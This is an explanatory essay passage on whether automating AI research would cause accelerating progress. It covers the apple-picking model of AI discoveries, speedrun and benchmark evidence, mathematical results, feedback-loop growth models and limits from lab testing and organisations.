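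The most direct way to test whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck would be to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial of this kind, with both staff and computing power assigned at random, among the evidence they wanted from AI companies. Because such a trial would be expensive, they suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling staff alone would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, computing power for experiments is not much of a bottleneck.

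## Whether AI finds only the easier discoveries

An automated researcher that costs little to copy may still be able to make only some of the discoveries that people can. If so, a million copies would quickly make those discoveries and then get stuck, even with plenty of computing power for experiments. In spring 2026, several prominent researchers thought AI agents (language models that use tools and do long tasks on their own) were in roughly this position. The agents were improving algorithms that experts had worked on for years, but seemed to be picking only the low-hanging fruit.

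### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI and human researchers to a robot and a person picking apples. The robot picks faster and more cheaply but can't reach above a certain height, while the person can reach the whole tree. If each has picked four apples, they look equally useful, even though the robot has few apples left within reach and the person has many.

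Let h be the share of discoveries within the agents' reach. People and agents search at the same time, with x_H and x_A the money spent on each, and r_H and r_A the rates at which a dollar turns up discoveries. The share of discoveries that nobody has made yet is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers discoveries that both can make, and the second covers those that only people can make.

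Suppose that h = 0.4, that a million dollars spent on people finds about a tenth of whatever remains (r_H = 0.1), and that agents search ten times as fast for the same money (r_A = 1). The share of discoveries found on a fresh problem is then:

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $2 million | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% | 52% |
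| $10 million | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $20 million | 40% | 86% | 89% |

With a budget of $5 million, agents and people have done about equally well. Doubling the budget raises people's results from 39% to 63% but adds almost nothing to the agents', so a second agent adds much less than a second person.

The best plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people once another dollar brings the same return from either. That happens when spending on agents reaches

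x_A = (1/r_A) ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H)]

which is ln 6, or about $1.8 million, in the example. However much money goes to agents, they can never save more than $5.1 million of human work, because that is what people would need to find the same 40%. Afterwards, people carry on finding a tenth of the remainder for each further million, exactly as before. In the language of growth theory, the agents have a level effect.

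A more capable model raises h and brings another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

The model also implies that an agent's score depends on who worked on the problem before it. Agents can add up to 20% of all the discoveries if people have already made half of them, but nothing if another agent of the same height has already worked on the problem. A benchmark that starts from a problem no one has worked on will therefore make agents look more useful than they would be at a company that already runs them every day.

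### When agents extend their own reach

If the discoveries are improvements to AI, the robot grows taller by eating the apples. Suppose that each generation of agents finds everything within its reach before a new generation replaces it. Let f(h) be how densely discoveries are packed at height h, and b how much each discovery adds to the reach of the next generation. If reach has just risen by a small amount Δ, the agents find f(h) × Δ new discoveries, which raise the reach of the next generation by

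b × f(h) × Δ

This is larger than the previous rise if

b × f(h) > 1

For example, suppose each discovery adds 0.008 to the agents' reach, which has just risen from 0.40 to 0.42. Three discoveries in that band would raise it by another 0.024, so progress would speed up, whereas two would raise it by only 0.016, so progress would slow down.

Whether the agents keep advancing depends on the number of discoveries just above their current reach rather than the total. If a tree had a huge crop at the top and a bare stretch in the middle, the agents would be stuck below the gap until people had found enough to get them across it. People can also make the condition harder to meet by getting to discoveries first. If they have already found half of the discoveries in the next band, only half are left for the agents, so b × f(h) has to exceed 2.

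Cunningham and Shetty present their model as a proof of concept, and it leaves out a good deal. No discovery makes another easier, and searching takes thought but no scarce computing power. They also define a low-hanging discovery as whatever an agent can find, so no single success could contradict the model. Its testable claim is that agents run out of discoveries sooner than people do.

### The evidence of spring 2026

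The best public record of progress in AI research comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. The official history credits AI systems with a part in four of them. Cunningham and Shetty report the sizes of several contributions:

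| Change | Source | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new method for adjusting the network during training | people | 21% |
| Adopting the FlexAttention library | people | 30% |
| Adapting connections between layers from computer vision | people | 8% |
| Replacing Python loops with faster library calls | AI system from Hiverge | about 1.2% |
| Combining two operations on the chip | AI system called Locus | about 0.9% |

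Muon was original research, and developers have since used it to train some of the largest open models. The AI contributions were standard tricks that would work on many programs.

But the size of a gain is a poor measure of how deep the idea was. Adopting FlexAttention mostly meant switching to a library that others had written, yet it cut training time by a larger percentage than Muon did. Both changes came early, when there was a lot of time to save. By the time AI systems began contributing, most human improvements were also small. One AI system noticed that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which no human contributor had spotted. Four records, each shared with a person, are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's.

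In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a similar small model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the improvements were real and that he had not found them himself, but he did not consider them novel research. Many adjusted numerical settings, and one kind only changed the random starting point.

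The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern in the problems Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, with about six hundred still open, and after that first wave people were chipping away at one or two. Tao compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In a mountain range, they can clear all the low walls, including some that people had not managed, but they are bad at the partial progress climbers make on their way up a high wall. Tao expects the next big advance in models to bring solutions to a few more problems.

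Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could then improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in about a week. Elsewhere in the same essay they say around a month, so the estimate is rough. Some gains were much larger than 1%. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of training its Gemini models by 23%.

### How far more money takes an agent

In July 2026 METR tried to measure the limit directly on the speedrun. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human expert would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the expert on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

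Interviews with two of the most prolific contributors suggested that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. That cost had not clearly risen as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which would put β, the fishing-out effect, close to zero over that range. METR doubts that β would stay close to zero over a wider range.

Six models then started from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 for computing. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest by then.

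The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two newer models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". The favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model arrived at by timing each step of training.

As the apple-picking model predicts, agents gained less from each additional dollar. But that model also predicts that progress stops almost completely, whereas the newer AI models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. If people could get a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

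*Infrathon* (2026) has since partly tested the claim that two agents are not worth two people. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the task of making AI software run faster. With the same total computing time, one long run beat several short, independent runs in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. Four short runs did about as well only on the smallest pieces of software. Independent copies seem largely to repeat each other's work, which is the stepping-on-toes effect again. But the short runs competed, with only the best one counted, so the experiment does not show what agents could do if they shared what they found.

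### Research without a score

In the speedrun, an agent can always use the time to check whether a change has helped, but most research questions have no such measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on questions of this kind, taken from the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

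They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments without help, which surprised most of the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with.

The agents struggled when a hypothesis ran into difficulty. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days writing up the claim that no solution of the kind existed. AI reviewers repeatedly warned both agents that their papers were not good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

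A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on one of the papers, although it found better data. This makes it less likely that a flaw in the software around the first model explains the mistakes. The evidence still covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that they were grading a machine's answer to a question they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research, and AI companies have released more capable models since.

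In these failures, the agents could reach the same ideas as the experts, at least at the outset, but they lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a good idea that had been badly tested. A limit on the ideas they could reach therefore does not describe the failures very well.

By October, newer models were showing some of that judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent carried it out, so skill at programming made no difference. On eight problems from AI research, they compared 20 models with 24 human experts who had worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each problem to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth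 of the cost. (The 95% interval for the advantage runs from 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold.)

This advantage in computing time had doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, however much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration, so the models were gaining speed much faster than they were gaining the ability to reach harder discoveries.

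Choosing experiments well would ease the shortage of experimental compute, since a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours has in effect twice as many chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and their test problems were easy to check and gave quick feedback. The AI models were also given the problems, so the benchmark does not test whether they can choose a question worth asking.

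### What AI contributes inside the companies

Contests and benchmarks don't show how much AI contributes where most AI research happens. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Favaro and Clark. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also cites Claude's rising success in open-ended programming sessions, as Kirgis and colleagues note, but another language model judged the sessions. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, because an engineer could write eight times as much code to test the same number of ideas.

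METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

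This counts against the view that agents have made only shallow improvements, since those would not obviously double the pace. But it does not refute the apple-picking model, because a company that gets a taller robot every few months would see rapid, smooth progress even if each robot stalled soon after it arrived. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

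Two weeks later METR published broader tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models could handle work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. They usually matched or beat the people who tried the same programming and optimisation tasks.

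The results were much weaker on work that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so the gap may not be permanent.

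The exact length of the horizons is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption it tested. A consistent error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Horizons on test tasks may also exaggerate what AI can do in everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, which real research projects often lack.

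### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for discoveries that are hard to make but easy to check. A proof may take centuries to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step.

In October 2026 AI overturned two hypotheses about the limits of computation. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The second hypothesis made the same claim about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, which took about n³ steps. Computer scientists had tried for decades to lower both exponents, and had built many other results on the assumption that nobody could.

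Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) refuted both hypotheses, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. They were able to improve it so soon that it seems to have been close to methods specialists already understood, although no specialist had found it.

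The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring any extra overhead, a list would need around 10^376 numbers before the new exponent for 3SUM halved the work. If discoveries were ranked by the size of the improvement, as in the speedrun, this one would fall below a change of settings. It matters because it removes a barrier that theorists had believed in.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge took part in the search himself, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

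The Lean community certified the proof the next day. It ran to 17 million lines, but a version posted five days after the release needed only 76,000, so most of the original detail was unnecessary. Computer checking establishes that every step is valid, but not whether the ideas are new. The apple-picking model also doesn't cover this collaboration, because it assumes that people and agents search separately, whereas Alpöge and Claude may together have reached something that neither would have reached alone.

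In another case from the same autumn, known ideas were clearly enough. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding another curve with a higher rank can't settle that question.

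### Taller, more thorough or easier to check

One explanation for all these results is that AI has become able to make harder discoveries. The clearest evidence is METR's experiment with the speedrun, because every model began from the same record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when measured again, while the other four models found real ones, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept finding more as they spent thousands of dollars. Results in mathematics also support this explanation. In the spring AI was solving the easiest of the Erdős problems, and by November it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

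Another possibility is that AI is mainly more thorough, and makes discoveries that people could have made but had not spent the time on. This explains Karpathy's 20 useful changes, the setting that the speedrun's program had been ignoring, and probably much of the progress on elliptic curves. A stock of neglected discoveries would produce a burst of progress and then run out. But neglect can't explain the results on the Riemann hypothesis or 3SUM, which generations of specialists had worked on.

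A third explanation is that AI's advantage is confined to problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI finds that the measured acceleration in AI abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can therefore train models on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. This fits the contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a failure, in the same month, to design a single useful test of AI, even though designing a test is much easier by human standards.

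AI's rising reach and the ease of checking results together best explain the evidence. AI can now make some of the hardest discoveries, provided it can reliably check whether it has succeeded. A single height h therefore describes AI's abilities poorly, because AI may solve a very difficult problem yet fail at a fairly easy one.

In the feedback loop in AI research, the cost of testing ideas matters as much as their difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that researchers can test cheaply, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and least with new model designs, whose benefits may show only in a large training run. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the others eventually account for nearly all the cost, and progress stalls after what they call a growth spurt. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that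 improve algorithms from the broad ones that other work requires. AI could use its narrow abilities to improve those same abilities at an accelerating rate, while the broad ones lag behind.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their test, that no one knows how much of AI research depends on open-ended judgement. A company might make most of its progress by improving things it can already measure, and it might also find ways to measure more. In their experiment, AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could train agents to satisfy them, and open-ended research would become another checkable task. But the experiment doesn't show whether they can tell the difference, because both papers in the experiment were bad and a reviewer that rejected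 everything would have done just as well.

Until such reviews are reliable, people have to do the checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev, 2026) describes an experiment in which large groups of agents wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The agents took a few weeks, but Gusev estimates that a full review of their output would take months.

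## Whether faster AI research speeds up other science and the economy

AI software could start improving much faster while medicine, energy and manufacturing kept improving at their old pace. The feedback loop in AI research needs only systems that are good at improving AI. A century of technological progress in a decade would need systems that are good at many other things, as well as laboratories, factories and firms that could keep up with them.

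### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't involve the broad ones.

Better algorithms may still raise broad capabilities. How much they do so depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

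growth of broad capabilities = pass-through × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 100% a year and the pass-through to broad capabilities is 0.5, so broad capabilities grow by 50% a year. Automated researchers then double the growth of algorithmic efficiency to 200% a year, but the pass-through falls to 0.2. Broad capabilities now grow by only 40% a year, so AI is becoming useful for other work more slowly than before AI research sped up.

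A lack of data might reduce how much faster AI research speeds up other work. AI companies have millions of graded attempts at programming tasks, but nobody has a similar record for running a hospital ward. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could surpass people at optimising algorithms without surpassing them at other practical work, and that a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

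Each doubling of training compute has raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly the same amount over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the pass-through is not falling. But the index is built from test scores, so it is least informative about the abilities that are hardest to score, and those are the most likely to lag.

Narrow and broad acceleration are also hard to separate. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of programming and mathematics, which have economic value. It could then broaden suddenly, because an AI used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and could then pick up broad skills quickly.

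### Sectors that feed one another

Automated researchers could improve other technologies as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software makes automated researchers cheaper to run. Some of these researchers design better chips, which can then run more researchers.

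Software and chips could accelerate together even if neither could sustain its progress alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each doubling of either technology leads to another half a doubling of the same technology. Alone, each would slow down, because one doubling leads to a half, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. Now suppose each doubling of one also brings 0.6 of a doubling in the other. If both have just doubled, the next round brings 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 doublings of each, and the round after that brings 1.21, so progress accelerates. If the effect of each on the other were 0.4 instead of 0.6, every round would be 10% smaller than the last, and the total for each would never exceed ten doublings.

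Let s and h be the effects of software and chips on themselves, both below 1, and a and b their effects on each other. Progress accelerates if

a × b > (1 − s)(1 − h)

In the first example, 0.36 is greater than 0.25. Because a and b are multiplied together, each field has to help the other. If better chips helped software enormously but better software did nothing for chip research, the left side would be zero.

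With more sectors, the effects form a square table, or matrix. Its dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures how much the whole network amplifies each round of progress (1.1 and 0.9 in the two examples). Growth becomes explosive if this number exceeds 1.

More capable AI can also speed up AI research through the economy. It raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips, which can run more automated researchers, more experiments and larger training runs. This would ease the shortage of experimental compute, but an intelligence explosion of this kind would depend on more hardware as well as better software.

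### Why the threshold is so low

In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues report that the growth rate would double if AI took over 8% of tasks in every sector, including research, and that growth would become explosive at 13%.

A simplified calculation gives nearly the same threshold. The supply of AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. Let AI do a share f of the tasks in every sector, and suppose that the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Effective labour then rises by f% everywhere, which eventually increases the supply of AI labour again:

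| Channel | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Better software, with returns to research of 1 | 1.0 × f% |
| Better chips, with returns to research of 5 | 5.0 × f% |
| More output, which buys more chips | 1.6 × f% |
| Total | 7.6 × f% |

The third row assumes that labour earns 60% of income and that returns to research in the rest of the economy are one third. The extra labour and better technology raise output by 0.6f% + 0.33f%, or 0.93f%. Reinvestment in ordinary buildings and machines raises this to 0.93f%/0.6, or about 1.6f%. Each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the one it started with if 7.6 × f exceeds 1, which requires f to be above 13%.

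Chips account for about two thirds of the total. Davidson and colleagues say in the column that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. In the simplified version, it does five times as much.

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified version, software research alone brings the loop to the threshold of 1, and the 5% elsewhere raises it to 1.33. If the returns to software research were only 0.5, the total would be 0.83 and growth would not explode. But AI could make up the difference by doing about 8% of the tasks elsewhere instead of 5%. Low returns to software research are therefore less of an obstacle once the loop includes chips and money.

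The 13% comes from a model in which no task can become a bottleneck. Bottlenecks would weaken the feedback loop unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

The calculation also assumes that returns to research stay constant no matter how many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers eventually run out of work that can be done in parallel. The essay still forecasts that automated research will bring a technological explosion, but probably later than the usual models predict.

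Automated research would also be slowed in chips, the sector that contributes most to the total, because researchers would have to wait for factories. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can invent, design and test software thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas testing a chip or a drug requires a physical process.

### One company's loop

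The economic loop can run through a single AI company as well as the whole economy. Better models bring in revenue, which the company spends on chips that help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop's strength to the research loop's, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1.

Their estimates put the research loop at about 0.6. If computing makes up two thirds of research spending, money closes the gap when each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the company's budget by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, so a company growing at that rate would have increased its revenue by at least 7% per point, which appears to be more than enough.

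That conclusion is shaky, though. Much of the revenue came from customers who were catching up with what earlier models could do, and investors, not customers, fund most of these companies' spending. If AI has made research staff twice as productive instead of four times, the budget has to grow by nearly 7% per point, which leaves no margin. A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but when every company tries to, they have to wait for new chip factories and power stations.

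### What scientists report

Most evidence from other sciences is about how researchers spend their time. Researchers in the Google survey said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and the full report, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), adds that they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours is equivalent to getting about 18% more done.

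Much of the extra work seems to pile up before the experiments. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of surveyed researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of hypotheses. The researchers came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

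Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. To check a result, a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that for work in the physical world, checking the model's output amounts to doing the experiment. He expects fields where ideas can be tested on a computer to speed up first.

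The study did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were, but Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If so, a lack of laboratory space is holding up discoveries, and building more laboratories would produce results quickly. If most of the hypotheses are plausible but wrong, AI has given scientists more hypotheses to sort through.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a similar pattern in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, although all of the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Faster reading and writing help in every field, but reading and writing rarely hold up experiments.

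### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

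AI may not account for all of the threefold difference, because ambitious scientists with large teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing occurs because AI works best where data are plentiful, so people who use it move towards established topics. About half of the researchers in the Google study said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it gave them better access to ideas from other disciplines.

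If AI concentrates researchers on well-studied topics, they will exhaust those topics sooner, and the fishing-out effect will look worse than it needs to. But a 4.6% contraction in breadth is small, and science could still make more discoveries overall. The existing evidence also has little bearing on agents, because most of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified as using AI used predictive models. Scientists have been training such models on their data for decades, while AI that reviews literature or helps design experiments is much newer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

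### From molecules to medicines

Drug development shows how much a gain at one stage helps at the next. The preclinical stage covers everything before the first human trial, including choosing a biological target and designing a molecule that acts on it. Phase I trials mainly test whether people tolerate the drug, phase II trials test for signs that it works, and phase III trials test it on many more patients.

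AI's clearest successes are preclinical. Biologists used to spend months or years determining the structure of a single protein. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes how, in July 2021, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 supplied predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins almost overnight. But a drug company that knows a protein's shape still doesn't know whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

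The first results from trials fit that distinction. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase II, which is about average. Ten trials are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules that people tolerate, but not yet better at choosing biological targets that affect disease. If phase I success rose from 50% to 87.5% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield 1.75 times as many medicines.

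One of the most promising individual results comes from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose a target and to design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a phase II trial of the drug in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups and was designed mainly to test safety, so it can't establish that the drug works.

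Even a perfectly designed drug would still have to go through trials, which take time. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists finalised the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public. Regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all of those eleven months, even though the process was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine.

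### How far the limits on testing could move

Some of these limits come from a lack of capacity, which money and robots could relieve. Laboratory robots can work all night, and an economy enriched by AI could afford far more of them. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, laboratories would become one more sector that grows with the rest. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, tells Hall that automated laboratories can currently do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive. AI that was good at robotics would ease both the engineering problems and the cost.

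Simulation could do more, because only roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If an AI could reliably predict which drugs would fail, the same number of trials would produce almost ten times as many medicines. This is the best reason to think that better software could transform medicine without a matching increase in physical experiments. But the AI would have to learn from measurements of human bodies, and the most relevant of these come from trials. Progress would therefore be slow at first, and would speed up if companies shared results from failed drugs as well as successful ones.

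Waiting time is the hardest limit to reduce. A trial of a dementia drug may have to run for years before the treated patients differ from the others. Running a hundred trials at once produces a hundred times as many results, but the first still arrives years later. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of the disease instead, such as a protein in the blood, if they already know that it predicts patients' outcomes. Without such a sign, a sudden acceleration in AI would take several years to affect medicine, and might then lead to a very large number of new drugs.

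### Research or ordinary work

If laboratory science responds slowly, AI could still transform the economy by doing other jobs. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of AI's economic effect will come from such jobs. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The essay attributes 0.2 percentage points to private research and a similar amount to public research, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend around 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, which makes ordinary work a much larger target for automation.

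Epoch AI adds that research is harder to automate than it looks. It judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, but for only one of the five most important, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs too.

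Growth theory appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) cites a review of the theory, which concludes that extensively automating production can raise the growth rate once, whereas extensively automating research can raise it without limit. The two views differ partly because Epoch AI measures what research contributed in the past, when people did it and their numbers grew slowly, while the theory describes what happens when research itself increases the supply of researchers. In the simplified calculation above, software and chips provide 6 of the 7.6 units of feedback, although only a small share of workers do research on either. Research's small share of past growth is therefore weak evidence about its role in a feedback loop, but it is a good guide to where AI would add most to output in the first few years.

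The prediction that research would be automated late has been only partly right. AI has proved theorems that specialists could not, and it does a growing share of AI research, while most ordinary jobs have changed much less. The prediction has been right so far in biology and medicine, where research requires manual work and equipment.

### Organisations as the limit

Ordinary work may change slowly even when AI can do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

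Companies' experience so far supports them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Public opposition to data centres can also slow the economic loop. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

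The best reply is that, unlike past technologies, sufficiently capable AI might not need people to reorganise around it. An agent that can take over a whole job, read the firm's documents and ask colleagues when unsure would fit in like a new employee. New firms could also start with AI doing most of the work and take customers from slower rivals. AI companies have changed how they work within months, but they are unusually good at using AI, and their employees can check much of its output by running it.

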